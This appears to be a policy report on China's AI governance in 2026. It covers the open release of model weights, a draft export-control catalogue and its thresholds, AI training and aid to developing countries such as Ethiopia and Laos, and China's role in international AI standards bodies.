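A former State Department official argued in Just Security in August 2026 for testing Chinese models faster and restricting them. The official complained that Chinese developers neither evaluate their models rigorously nor publish much about them, and that the policy world has given them a "free pass" while scrutinising American ones. The complaint about uneven scrutiny has some merit, since Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to which Britain's AI Security Institute devoted a report. The charge against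 the developers looks less fair after DeepSeek commissioned an evaluation from Concordia and accepted the unflattering results. A ban on model weights would be hard to enforce once thousands of copies exist outside China. It would probably be most effective at controlling government purchases and least effective at stopping the criminals whom safety testers worry about.

### Signs of a guiding hand

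The clearest evidence of state direction would be an explicit instruction, such as a grant that a company must repay if it keeps its weights closed. The reward schemes in the AI+ opinions are therefore worth watching. If ministries began paying companies based on how often their models are downloaded abroad, the spread of the models would become state policy in a much stronger sense.

Evidence about who owns the developers and who covers their losses would also help. Yicai reported in November 2026 that a DeepSeek funding round had 31 investors and that the founder remained in control. If state funds repeatedly rescued developers whose free models had ruined them, commercial motives would no longer explain why the models stayed free. A disagreement between a developer and the state would be more revealing. Moonshot might decide, for instance, that it could earn more by keeping its next model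 closed. Officials would be directing the spread if they talked it out of that decision, but not if they let it go ahead.

Researchers could compare countries that received Chinese-financed data centres with countries of similar income that did not, and track which models their companies and ministries used before and after. If the use of Chinese models jumped only in the countries with the data centres, that would suggest the state was responsible. If use rose just as fast in the others, as it has among South Korean developers without any such help, the models' price and quality would be the better explanation.

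## Will Beijing keep its strongest models open to foreigners?

Beijing has kept them open so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, nineteen days after two Chinese ministries proposed export controls that would cover models of its size. Under the proposal, companies could still release such models but would need a licence each time. It is not yet clear whether officials would ever refuse one.

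Each download of an open-weight model adds to China's influence and supports Beijing's claim to be sharing AI with the world, but it also puts some of the country's best technology permanently beyond the government's control. Gu Lingyun, a scholar at Peking University, raised this worry at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, according to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026). API access carries less of this risk.

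### The talks of mid-2026

From June 2026 the Ministry of Commerce held closed meetings with AI companies about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) recounts a July Reuters report that the authorities had discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that the limits might extend to unreleased models. Cheung and Wang add that officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the ministry was also consulting chip companies. By then the options included controls on training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

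Legal scholars had already sketched a possible system. At the court's roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to file basic open-source technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. In principle, developers would not open-source technology that bears directly on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, such as those that could help make biological or chemical weapons.

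Moonshot still uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Reuters had not named it among the companies in the talks. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, a newsletter article written during the talks, stressed that officials had decided nothing. It advised businesses that depend on a Chinese open model to keep a backup supplier.

### What the draft catalogue would control

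On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of China's technology export catalogue. The draft adds 14 technologies to the prohibited category, which companies may not export at all, and 26 to the restricted category, which they need a licence to export. Of these 40 additions, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine.

AI has been in the catalogue since August 2020, but the law firm Clifford Chance found no AI technology in the prohibited category when it wrote *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, after an earlier draft revision of December 2022. The new draft would add AI technology to that category. The main AI entries below come from Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the Chinese annex item by item. Additions come from Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI,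 biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and, on "important data", from ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

| Category | What the draft would cover |
|---|---|
| Prohibited models | Large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service |
| Prohibited agents | Agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work |
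| Restricted models | Models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, or with at least 2 trillion parameters, or in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export; also models of any size trained on "important data" |
| Restricted agents | Systems that can break a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and use at least 200 tools |
| Restricted hardware technology | Design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, advanced chip packaging, and the technology of clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators |

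Core data and important data are terms from China's Data Security Law of 2021. Core data concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is a lower grade, which ministries and regions define in their own lists.

A model can exceed one of the three thresholds for restricted models without exceeding the others. By a common rule of thumb, training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. Kimi K3.1 Pro activates 104 billion parameters, so it would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, more than four times what Alibaba used for Qwen. It may well be under that threshold. But it has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, which puts it over the size threshold if the ministries count all parameters and not just the active ones.

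The ranking threshold is the least predictable. A model in the top ten at release could drop out a few months later and no longer need a licence, unless it also exceeded one of the fixed limits. The definition leaves open which evaluations count as mainstream. There are dozens of public leaderboards, and a modest model that excels at one task might reach the top ten on one of them.

The ministries would exempt from the controls technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. They would also exempt small models that run on a user's own device, and foreign use of a restricted model through an API, website, app or software as a service. Other exports could qualify for help such as automatic licensing. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* lists open-source AI exports, computing centres that Chinese firms build and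 operate abroad, chip fabrication abroad, joint research using overseas resources, and work on international standards.

Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology in the draft has had to register the export first on the commerce ministry's online system. The requirement covers sales of the technology to foreigners, licences for its use abroad and changes in who owns or controls it. It also applies to exports that had begun but were not complete by that date. Registration is not an export licence, and the requirement will apply in this form only until the revised catalogue takes effect.

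### Four exports under the draft

A bank in Jakarta could pay a Chinese developer for API access to a restricted model and use it to sort customers' letters, and neither side would need a licence. The exclusion could also let some technology out unnoticed through distillation, if a customer trained its own model on the answers. The position is less clear if the developer trained the model on core data. The ministry's explanation, as Token Runner translates it, excludes services that use *restricted* models and does not mention prohibited ones, so the bank would probably not be allowed to use a model trained on core data, even through an API.

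The exemption for public technology does not help a Shanghai developer that wants to publish the weights of a new model with 2.5 trillion parameters, since the weights become public only when it uploads them. For now, the developer has to register before the upload. Once the ministries adopt the draft, it would need a licence, though it could apply for an automatic one. Officials could stop the release only before the upload, because afterwards the weights would count as public and anyone could pass them on.

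The word "automatic" suggests that the ministry would approve every complete application, but the ministry has so far promised only to apply such measures in certain cases. It is also uncertain whether automatic licensing would cover an open model trained on important data, or whether putting weights on a Chinese website that foreigners can reach counts as an export. The list includes AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, which the best general models can already do. The draft does not clearly separate tools built for this purpose from general models that have learned to do it.

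In the third case, a Chinese cloud company copies a restricted model to its own data centre in Malaysia. This is an export even though the model never leaves the company. Here too the company could get an automatic licence, and its foreign customers could then use the model through an API without further permission. The ministry describes such centres as self-built and self-operated, so a company that rents space in someone else's building cannot be sure it qualifies. If the company installed the model on the Malaysian government's own servers, it would need an ordinary licence, unless the developer had already published the weights. The draft would therefore make it easier to publish a model's weights than to install the model for one foreign customer.

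Finally, imagine that a foreign mining group offers to buy a model that a company has trained on unpublished geological surveys. If the state classes the surveys as core data, the company may not sell the model. If they are only important data, it could apply for a licence, however small the model. The text leaves unclear how much core data makes a model prohibited. It also refers to models trained on core data and then offered as a service, which leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers a model that the company has used only internally. The mining group could not easily check which rule applies, because it cannot see the training data.

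### The government's reasons

The commerce ministry presents the revision as routine. In Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the ministry points out that it has adjusted the catalogue since 2001 and that other major economies also control exports, and it denies targeting any country. It says it wants to prevent loss of control over technology and "improper proliferation", and its main example is AI that writes and alters malicious code to attack infrastructure. Reuters links this concern to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to seek their own versions.

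Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, gives a more commercial reason in Global Times. Cui says that foreign governments restrict China's research while trying to extract its technology, and that the catalogue keeps the best of that technology from being "cherry-picked". Cui's argument is harder to reconcile with the idea of AI as an international public good than the one about malicious code is, because it treats the technology as an advantage worth keeping.

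The claim that the revision is routine is only partly convincing. The ministries revise the catalogue regularly, but at least one revision came during a dispute. In August 2020 President Trump ordered a ban on dealings with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Three weeks later, as Clifford Chance recounts, the commerce ministry restricted exports of technology for personalised recommendations, which a buyer of TikTok would have wanted. The latest draft came during a trade truce between China and the United States. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), sees the draft as a sign that the truce is fragile and warns that Washington may retaliate.

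The draft appeared three months after Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries should not stretch the idea of national security too far on AI. Chinese officials can reply that their controls apply equally to every country, unlike American controls on advanced chips, and leave foreigners free to use the models online. But a poor country with no dispute with China would face the same licence requirement as the United States. In one respect the draft goes further than an American rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. Washington withdrew that rule before it took effect.

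### What open models stand to lose

Critics mainly worry that a light procedure could become burdensome. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes concern that the rules will make it harder for companies to take their models abroad, just as developers elsewhere are turning to Chinese models as a cheap alternative to American ones. Gradient Flow had warned during the summer that users should no longer assume that every new Chinese model will be released worldwide, at once and with downloadable weights. The fear is reasonable even if officials intend no harm, because a company that needs permission for its next release has a reason to avoid upsetting the people who grant it. It may decide not to submit some models, and outsiders would never see them.

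The paperwork alone may burden smaller companies. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted by China Money Network, says registration applies to more than ordinary technology transfers and could affect cross-border investments and corporate deals.

Others expect little to change. The commerce ministry's spokesperson promised that "the vast majority" of AI technologies "will remain freely exportable", according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026). Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, a consultancy in Berlin, agrees that export controls are not bans in most cases. The draft is milder than the measures Reuters described in July, since it does not restrict online access, and milder than Chen Bing's proposal, which would have required security assessments of frontier open-source models.

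Some in the industry welcome the rules. In 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), a Chinese business news report, the founder of a start-up says that small companies previously had to guess what the authorities would allow and held back abroad to be safe. A brokerage analyst adds that foreign customers had been waiting to see whether Chinese models carried legal risks. Both speak anonymously, and either would have found it awkward to criticise a new government policy in the Chinese press. But their point about uncertainty is sensible, because a clear rule can be easier to follow than an unwritten one.

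A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of today's largest models has little effect on national security. The engineer's reasoning was that most people cannot run such a model on a dangerous scale, and the one country that could, the United States, has better models. This is only partly reassuring, because a well-funded group of hackers could rent enough chips to run Kimi K3.1 Pro. The argument would also be weaker if Chinese models caught up with American ones.

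Cheung and Wang also argue that open weights serve Beijing's idea of security. With the weights, the Chinese government, banks and armed forces can run a model offline, on secret data, without fear that a supplier will cut them off. This explains why Chinese institutions want the weights, but a developer could give the weights to the army privately, so it does not explain why foreigners should have them. Their argument about computing power is a better reason for openness towards foreigners. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. Publishing a model lets programmers around the world improve it on their own machines, and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to it. On this reasoning, Beijing's interest in openness could weaken as China's supply of chips improves.

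### After the draft

The registration system worked quickly at first. On 22 October, six days after the draft came out, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered (第一财经, *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用*, 2026). MiniMax confirmed its own registration the next day in a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange, which covers the open release and overseas licensing of several recent models and of others still to come (第一财经, *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续*, 2026). If a company can register models before releasing them, the procedure probably does not involve a close examination of each one. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, so the state-linked account is the only source for its registration.

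The account also described the two companies as having obtained the *right* to release their models openly and license them abroad. This makes registration, an ordinary filing, look like official approval, and it may make foreign customers suspicious of Chinese models without such approval.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and by early December the ministries had apparently not issued a final catalogue. Their record suggests it could take a while. They published an earlier draft on 30 December 2022 and took comments until 28 January 2023, as Akin Gump's *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment* (2022) notes, but did not adopt the final version until December 2023. Companies may get no time to prepare for the new catalogue. The most recent revision, Announcement No. 28 of July 2025, took effect on the day the ministries published it.

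Beijing has moved faster to control robot exports. From 29 December, exporters will need licences for certain legged and wheel-legged robots and their components, software and related technology, according to TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026). The rule covers finished robots, whereas the draft catalogue generally does not cover products.

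Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best evidence so far of how the draft has affected open models. The wait for its weights was twelve days, compared with eleven for Kimi K3 in July, before the new registration duty existed. On this evidence, the draft has not noticeably delayed Moonshot. However, one release under a temporary rule cannot show how officials will handle licences. Developers may also become more cautious on their own, as DeepSeek did in December when it decided to test its models more strictly before releasing them.

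A longer gap between a model's launch and the publication of its weights would be an early warning of state restrictions, especially if it appeared at several companies at once. A closed model would be weaker evidence, because ByteDance already keeps its Doubao models closed and Alibaba sells Qwen 3 Max through an API without publishing its weights. Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January between engineers who wanted to publish weights in full and managers who cared more about income from the API. If Alibaba's next flagship stays closed, the managers may have prevailed without state intervention. The ministry could remove much of the doubt by publishing how many licences it grants for open releases, how long they take and how many applications it refuses.

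## What does China's AI training and aid give developing countries?

China's AI training has so far given most participating countries a few places on courses lasting one or two weeks. China spends far more on networks and data centres abroad, but much of that money comes as loans. Chinese officials present both as "capacity-building", meaning help for countries to build and use AI themselves.

### Promises since 2024

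On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. It encourages rich countries, and developing ones "in a position to do so", to offer training, seminars, joint laboratories and AI centres. It covers only non-military AI, and any transfer of technology is to be "on mutually agreed terms". The resolution sets no sums or deadlines and does not oblige China to provide anything. That helps explain its popularity. It had over 140 sponsors and American backing, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

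Accounts differ on who proposed the resolution. Basu credits the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia co-chair, but the group did not yet exist. China's foreign minister, Wang, was still only proposing it in a UN speech that September, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (2024). The group first met on 3 December, five months after the vote (United Nations, *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation*, 2024). The mistake may have arisen because China tabled the resolution "together with the core group", a different set of countries, according to a summary of a later UN event (United Nations, 2025). China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, also overstated the group's age in May 2026, describing it as more than two years old 17 months after its first meeting (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance,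 *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation*, 2026).

In the same speech, Wang announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, with ten actions in five areas: infrastructure, industrial uses, training, data and safety. He gave a number and a deadline for only one action, a promise to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. Xi added three more measurable promises in July 2026. On the same day, the NDRC and other departments issued a further plan covering eight areas, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

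| Promise | Made | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025 | September 2024 | Three workshops linked to the Group of Friends, one of them held before the promise |
| 5,000 training places over five years | July 2026 | Too recent to judge |
| AI centres with six regional blocs | July 2026 | BRICS and ASEAN centres already existed, and a third was planned |
| AI weather warnings in 30 countries | July 2026 | System installed in seven countries by April 2026 |

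China may still have kept its promise of ten workshops, because Chinese ministries also run courses outside the group that may count toward the total. The count of three comes from Fu, who said in May 2026 that the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, with nearly 200 representatives in all (China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026)). A list of the events would show whether China held all ten.

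### The 5,000 places

Xi's pledge comes to 1,000 places a year, open to developing countries in general. If China shared them equally among the 134 developing countries in the Group of 77, a UN bloc, each would get seven or eight. An equal split among only the 37 countries that had signed WAICO's founding agreement by August 2026 would give each about 27.

Even so, the pledge would be a large increase. The workshop in Beijing in May 2025 had 37 participants from 35 countries and ran from Monday to Saturday, according to China Daily (2025). The one in Shanghai that October had 38 participants from 21 countries, according to Yao. China would have to hold a workshop of this size every two weeks to fill 1,000 places.

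Xi did not say how long each of the 5,000 training places would last, which matters more than how many there are. If everyone attended a six-day workshop, they would receive 30,000 days of teaching in total, about as much as 150 university students get in a year. Danil Kerimi, who sits on an oversight committee of the UN's intellectual property agency, told the Chinese broadcaster CGTN that Xi had given "a real number that will have to be met" (Wu, 2026), but officials could meet it cheaply by keeping the courses short. Company programmes can be much bigger. Yao reports that Huawei has agreed with Peru's government to train 20,000 young Peruvians, four times Xi's figure in a single country, though this is also a promise, not a count of people trained.

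A two-week course in Shanghai in April 2026 gives a good idea of what participants learn. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026), the science ministry hosted 21 people from 12 countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda. Eighteen lecturers covered subjects including steel production, healthcare, machine vision and seismic surveys. At least five of the lecturers came from companies, including ByteDance, MiniMax and the phone maker OPPO. The participants also visited the payments company Ant Group.

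Such a course has almost as many lecturers as students and changes subject every few hours. So it can show officials what AI is used for and whom to contact about it, but it cannot teach them to build a model. This may suit civil servants who have to decide what to buy, although it also introduces Chinese companies to future customers.

### Centres and weather warnings

Xi promised "application cooperation centers" with ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Latin American and Caribbean states, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), a security and economic bloc whose members include China, Russia, Pakistan and several Central Asian states. The BRICS centre had already opened in Shanghai in January 2025, and China had published a plan for the SCO one.

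The ASEAN centre is in Nanning, capital of the Guangxi region on the Vietnamese border. It occupies about 19,000 square metres, and Vietnam's leader, Tô Lâm, visited in April 2026, according to the Vietnamese website index.vn. A business alliance attached to the ASEAN project began with 55 members, and its founders include the chip designer Moore Threads and the telecoms company ZTE, according to Seetao, a trade site. The centre therefore seems to be at least partly a place for Chinese companies to find customers, though it could also be useful to buyers in ASEAN countries, such as a Vietnamese hospital looking for software.

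The weather-warning system, called MAZU, is more clearly a public service. China's meteorological agency combines AI forecasts with data on floods, storms and other hazards, and either installs the system in a country or lets local forecasters use it online. Yao reports that by April 2026 it was installed in seven countries, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands, while more than 40 used it online. Three months later, Xi pledged to "enable 30 countries to use" it. China had already met that target if online use counts, but would need to install the system in 23 more countries if Xi meant full installation.

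### The Digital Silk Road

Training and centres are small compared with the Digital Silk Road, China's drive since 2015 to export digital infrastructure. In *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road*, a study for the Atlantic Council, Thibaut (2026) describes it as more a loose framework than a single programme. Beijing sets priorities, companies find the projects, and some apply the Digital Silk Road label to deals they were making anyway. By 2021 Huawei had built half of Africa's 3G networks and around 70 per cent of its 4G networks.

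Chinese state banks often lend host governments the money to buy Chinese equipment. About 85 per cent of China's development finance is debt, according to Thibaut, so much of what is called aid has to be repaid. The research groups RAND and AidData found 155 projects between 2000 and 2017 that used AI or prepared for its use, in 65 poorer countries. They were worth $4.5 billion in total, an average of about $29 million each. AidData estimates that by 2021 China had committed or financed over $74 billion in digital projects of all kinds, but public figures often mix money promised with money spent.

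The gap between Chinese and American funding helps explain why governments accept these terms. According to an American government audit that Thibaut cites, China provided $679 billion for infrastructure in five sectors from 2013 to 2021, while the United States provided $76 billion in the same sectors. These figures cover far more than digital projects and don't measure training, but they suggest that a government turning down a Chinese loan for a network could not count on an American one instead.

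### Ethiopia: a lecturer brings a course home

In April 2026 Kedir Yassin Hussen, a lecturer at the University of Gondar in northern Ethiopia, attended a course in Beijing with colleagues from ten African countries. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, ran it with Peking University and a scientific council of the African Union. *Can China-Africa AI cooperation turn access into local capability?* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news site China Economic Net, describes a much more technical programme than the one in Shanghai. The lecturers studied processor design, compilers (programs that translate code for a chip) and how to train one model on many machines. They practised on FlagOS, BAAI's open-source software for running AI on different makes of chip.

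In May, Kedir spent six days teaching the material to colleagues and students in Gondar, using computing power supplied through FlagOS. The course thus had a local teacher, but the software and at least some of the machines were not under local control. China Economic Net does not report who paid for the course or how long Gondar can keep using the computers.

Other Ethiopians describe problems that a course in Beijing cannot solve. Fitsum Assamnew Andargie, who leads an AI laboratory at Addis Ababa University, said his students started out on laptops and free online services. When the laboratory gave them its own servers, demand rose so quickly that the laboratory needed staff and procedures to share out computing time. He also said that researchers spent more time on experiments than on turning the results into services people could use. He was speaking at a conference in Shanghai, where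 guests tend to be polite, so his frankness makes his account somewhat more credible.

Ethiopia's government has meanwhile tied itself more closely to China. It was one of WAICO's founding signatories in July, according to *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (Addamah, 2026).

### Laos: a national model with Chinese help

On 23 February 2025, the Chinese region of Guangxi and Laos agreed to set up an AI centre, the first between China and an ASEAN country. Lingua Sinica's *China and Laos Build AI Innovation Cooperation Center* presents it as a step in carrying out the 2024 action plan. Guangxi's government also has its own reasons to become ASEAN's gateway to Chinese technology.

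According to Yao, the centre is meant to provide computing infrastructure, a base for developing Lao-language models, and help with models for particular industries. Its main product so far is LaoAI, a national language model trained on Lao text and released in September 2025. Few commercial developers would build such a model for a country of under eight million people, so LaoAI is a real benefit if it works well. Yao does not say how many people use it, and it is unclear who pays for the centre, how many Lao engineers work there, or whether they could retrain the model on their own.

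Local opinion is hard to find outside official statements. *Guangxi Joins Hands with ASEAN to Step into the AI Era* (2025), from the Lao state news agency KPL, says the centre will "systematically enhance Laos' foundational capabilities". The People's Daily used almost the same words, so KPL's praise is probably not an independent judgement. The Star's *Laos moves into digital age with 'Three Hubs' vision* (2025) reports that the Lao government plans a regional hub for digital technology under the Belt and Road, so it does want Chinese help.

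Laos's draft AI strategy more openly acknowledges shortages of infrastructure, skilled people and data, and weak coordination between institutions, according to NUS's *ASEAN Regional AI Governance Roundtable (Vientiane, Lao PDR)*, a summary of a meeting in the Lao capital. The strategy puts rules and gradual training ahead of rapid deployment. Google's charitable arm paid for the meeting, so American money supports part of the discussion about AI governance even in a country as close to China as Laos.

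### Does the aid build local skill?

Gondar is the best evidence that the training can reach people beyond those who attend. A course for lecturers reaches many more people than a course for officials, because each lecturer can teach a new class every year. Khaled Ghedira, vice-chair of the African Union's scientific council, said in July that several others from the first group had also begun teaching. Still, six days in one computer laboratory is a small start, and Ghedira added that African institutions would have to take ownership of the training for it to last.

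Yao, whose report otherwise praises China's efforts, argues that good cooperation should go beyond equipment, platform access and "short-term training". The Group of Friends' workshops are short-term training, which may be useful to the people who attend but is unlikely to have much effect on a country's supply of engineers.

Aid can also help people without teaching them anything about AI. In Cambodia's Takeo province, a pilot project brought feeding drones and water monitors to shrimp farms, and Xinhua's *China's AI solutions power development, improve safety across Global South* (2026) claims that farmers more than tripled their yearly income per hectare. If the figure is right and still holds after the cost of the drones, the farmers can benefit without knowing how to program them, though they will need someone nearby who can repair them.

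### Does it create dependence?

Thibaut argues that changing supplier gets harder with each layer of Chinese technology a government buys. Once it has a Chinese telecoms network, it is simpler to buy a data centre from the same supplier, and then the cloud service and city cameras that run on that data centre. Each purchase is reasonable on its own, especially as Chinese cloud services in Southeast Asia often cost 20 to 40 per cent less than American ones. After several purchases, however, changing supplier means replacing equipment, moving data and retraining staff all at once.

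Cambodia shows how a country can rely on a Chinese supplier even when its government wants independence. A local company, ByteDC, offers ministries and banks a "sovereign" cloud built on Huawei's software. The data stay in Cambodia, but ByteDC presumably still relies on Huawei for updates and repairs.

The argument is strong for networks and clouds, though American cloud companies tie in their customers in much the same way. It is weaker for training. FlagOS is meant to work on many makes of chip, so a student who learns on it should find it easier to change chip supplier. BAAI's chief engineer, Lin Yonghua, also wants it to bring idle hardware into use in developing countries. The risk in Gondar is that the classes may stop if the free computing does.

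### Does it carry Chinese rules?

The 2024 resolution is poor evidence for this. Basu describes it as linking AI to national sovereignty, but the text never uses the word "sovereignty" and refers several times to human rights. It also declares that states should enjoy "equal opportunities" in AI while respecting intellectual property.

Later changes to that phrase support the critics better. In September 2025 the SCO's leaders declared that, "in line with" the resolution, all countries enjoy the equal *right* to develop and use AI. They used Beijing's wording instead of the compromise the General Assembly had adopted, and they left out intellectual property. They also agreed to coordinate governance rules and technical standards on the basis of national sovereignty, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

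The courses openly teach Chinese rules. At the Shanghai course in April 2026, one lecturer explained how China balances development and security, an associate dean from a school of Marxism discussed China's governance model, and a company executive spoke on "information management". Foreign officials might go home wanting to copy China's approach, or they might only understand it better. American and European courses also teach their own countries' approaches.

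Research on Chinese finance in general finds some political effect. Damian Raess, Wanlin Ren and Patrick Wagner, whom Thibaut cites, found that countries receiving more of China's semi-commercial finance vote more like China in the UN General Assembly. But a country's politics could instead affect how much it borrows. Thibaut also reports a study finding that Latin American governments that already disagreed with Washington were more inclined to borrow from Beijing. Neither study is about AI, and critics still lack an example of a law changed by Chinese training.

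### Records that would settle these claims

China could publish where trainees come from, who employs them, how long each course lasts and what trainees are doing two years later. Because the pledged places are spread over five years, researchers could test the courses fairly by comparing people who attend in 2027 with accepted applicants who have to wait until 2029. If both groups ended up teaching or building AI at the same rate, the courses would have added little. The NDRC already publishes ten examples of AI cooperation every year, and it would learn more and persuade more sceptics if it included some failures.

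A country's dependence on China would show in its contracts, including whether a loan requires Chinese equipment, who holds the administrator passwords and what it would cost to leave. Laos could test its own dependence cheaply by asking its engineers to retrain and run LaoAI for a month without their Chinese partners.

To find out whether countries that receive China's aid also adopt its AI rules, researchers would need the course materials and the draft AI laws of countries that sent officials, along with drafts from similar countries that did not. If Chinese wording appeared only in the drafts of countries that sent officials, and only after the courses, it would be hard to explain unless the courses had influenced those drafts.

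MAZU is the easiest project to judge, because its warnings can be compared with the storms and floods that occur. The weather services of the seven countries could publish how many hours' warning it gave, which events it missed and how often it raised false alarms.

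## How much does China shape technical standards for AI?

China's influence appears to vary widely between standards bodies. Chinese organisations made 47 per cent of the written contributions in 2025 to the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunication agency, according to Japan's communications ministry (2026). The main international committee on AI has an American chair and secretariat, and Chinese experts had led only six of its published documents by the end of 2025. Neither figure measures whether anyone outside China follows what these bodies publish.

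### From proposal to publication

SC 42, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), dates from 2017. ISO lists the American standards institute ANSI as its secretariat and Wael Diab as its chair until the end of 2027. Its members are national standards bodies with one vote each. A Chinese company with an idea for a standard would go through roughly these stages:

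1. The company persuades China's standards administration to submit the proposal. The other members vote on whether to start the project, and several of them must promise experts.
2. A working group writes the text under a convenor, who chairs the meetings, and an editor, who keeps the draft.
3. Members send in comments, and the group accepts, rejects or negotiates each one.
4. Members vote on the finished draft. A full international standard needs two-thirds of the participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it.
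5. ISO and IEC publish the text, often about three years after the proposal.

SC 42 also produces technical specifications, which are more provisional, and technical reports, which only give information.

Companies and universities can join the ITU alongside governments and submit proposals in their own name. Its standards arm has ten study groups. In each one, rapporteurs lead discussion of particular topics and editors draft the standards, which the ITU calls Recommendations. The experts work by consensus. A finished draft usually goes out for a last call for comments and becomes a Recommendation if nobody raises a serious objection. In one round of this fast procedure, the ITU approved 32 of 34 texts. Texts that could affect regulation or policy go through a slower, traditional procedure, in which a single government can block approval.

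The support a Chinese company needs for a proposed standard depends on the forum. At SC 42, it needs its own government's backing and then the votes of other countries' standards bodies. At the ITU, it can start the process by itself, often in groups where American organisations submit very little. Developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*, so these standards may reach governments that an industry association's would not.

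All these standards are voluntary at first. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments are supposed to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, so a standard can become law in a country that had no part in writing it. As Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin (2025) point out in *Strategic technology competition revisited*, governments can also make a standard a condition of selling in their market, or cite it when they buy equipment.

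### China's own standards system

The Standardization Administration of China approves national projects and represents the country in ISO and IEC, while the industry ministry represents it at the ITU, according to *China's rise as a standards power*, a study by the Dutch research institute Clingendael. Experts from companies and state institutes write the standards in technical committees. The Chinese AI committee mirrors SC 42, its ISO and IEC counterpart, by following the international work and preparing China's position. An institute under the industry ministry runs the Chinese committee's secretariat. A second committee, TC260, covers security and mirrors ISO and IEC's cybersecurity committee, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025).

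The force of a Chinese standard depends on its type:

| Type | Force | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| National, code GB | Compulsory | How to label AI-generated content |
| National, code GB/T | Voluntary | Assessing how well an organisation manages AI risks |
| National guidance, code GB/Z | Advice, often on technology that is still changing | How AI agents connect to each other |
| Sector | Usually voluntary, for one industry | Collecting data to train robots |
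| Association | Voluntary, from an industry group | A framework for trustworthy machine learning |

Several standards exist mainly to help regulators. Companies use the labelling standard to carry out a legal duty, and TC260's question banks to test a chatbot before filing it. Three more standards set tests for the performance, safety and service of large models, to support the rules on deepfakes and generative AI. Siemens was the only foreign company to work on the first two of these three, according to the 2025 *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* by SESEC, a European-funded project that follows Chinese standards.

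Companies can end up having to follow a voluntary standard even if no rule requires it. The voluntary standard on AI risk management grades organisations on six abilities, including risk assessment and monitoring. The institute behind it has announced trial assessments in software, internet services, finance and the defence industry. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) warns that Chinese customers may soon ask their suppliers for a grade, in which case a foreign supplier would need one to win the contract.

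Companies can also resist. In April 2026 the committee reviewed draft guidance on a single way to program different makes of AI chip. The draft drew overwhelmingly negative comments because many major chipmakers could not meet its requirements.

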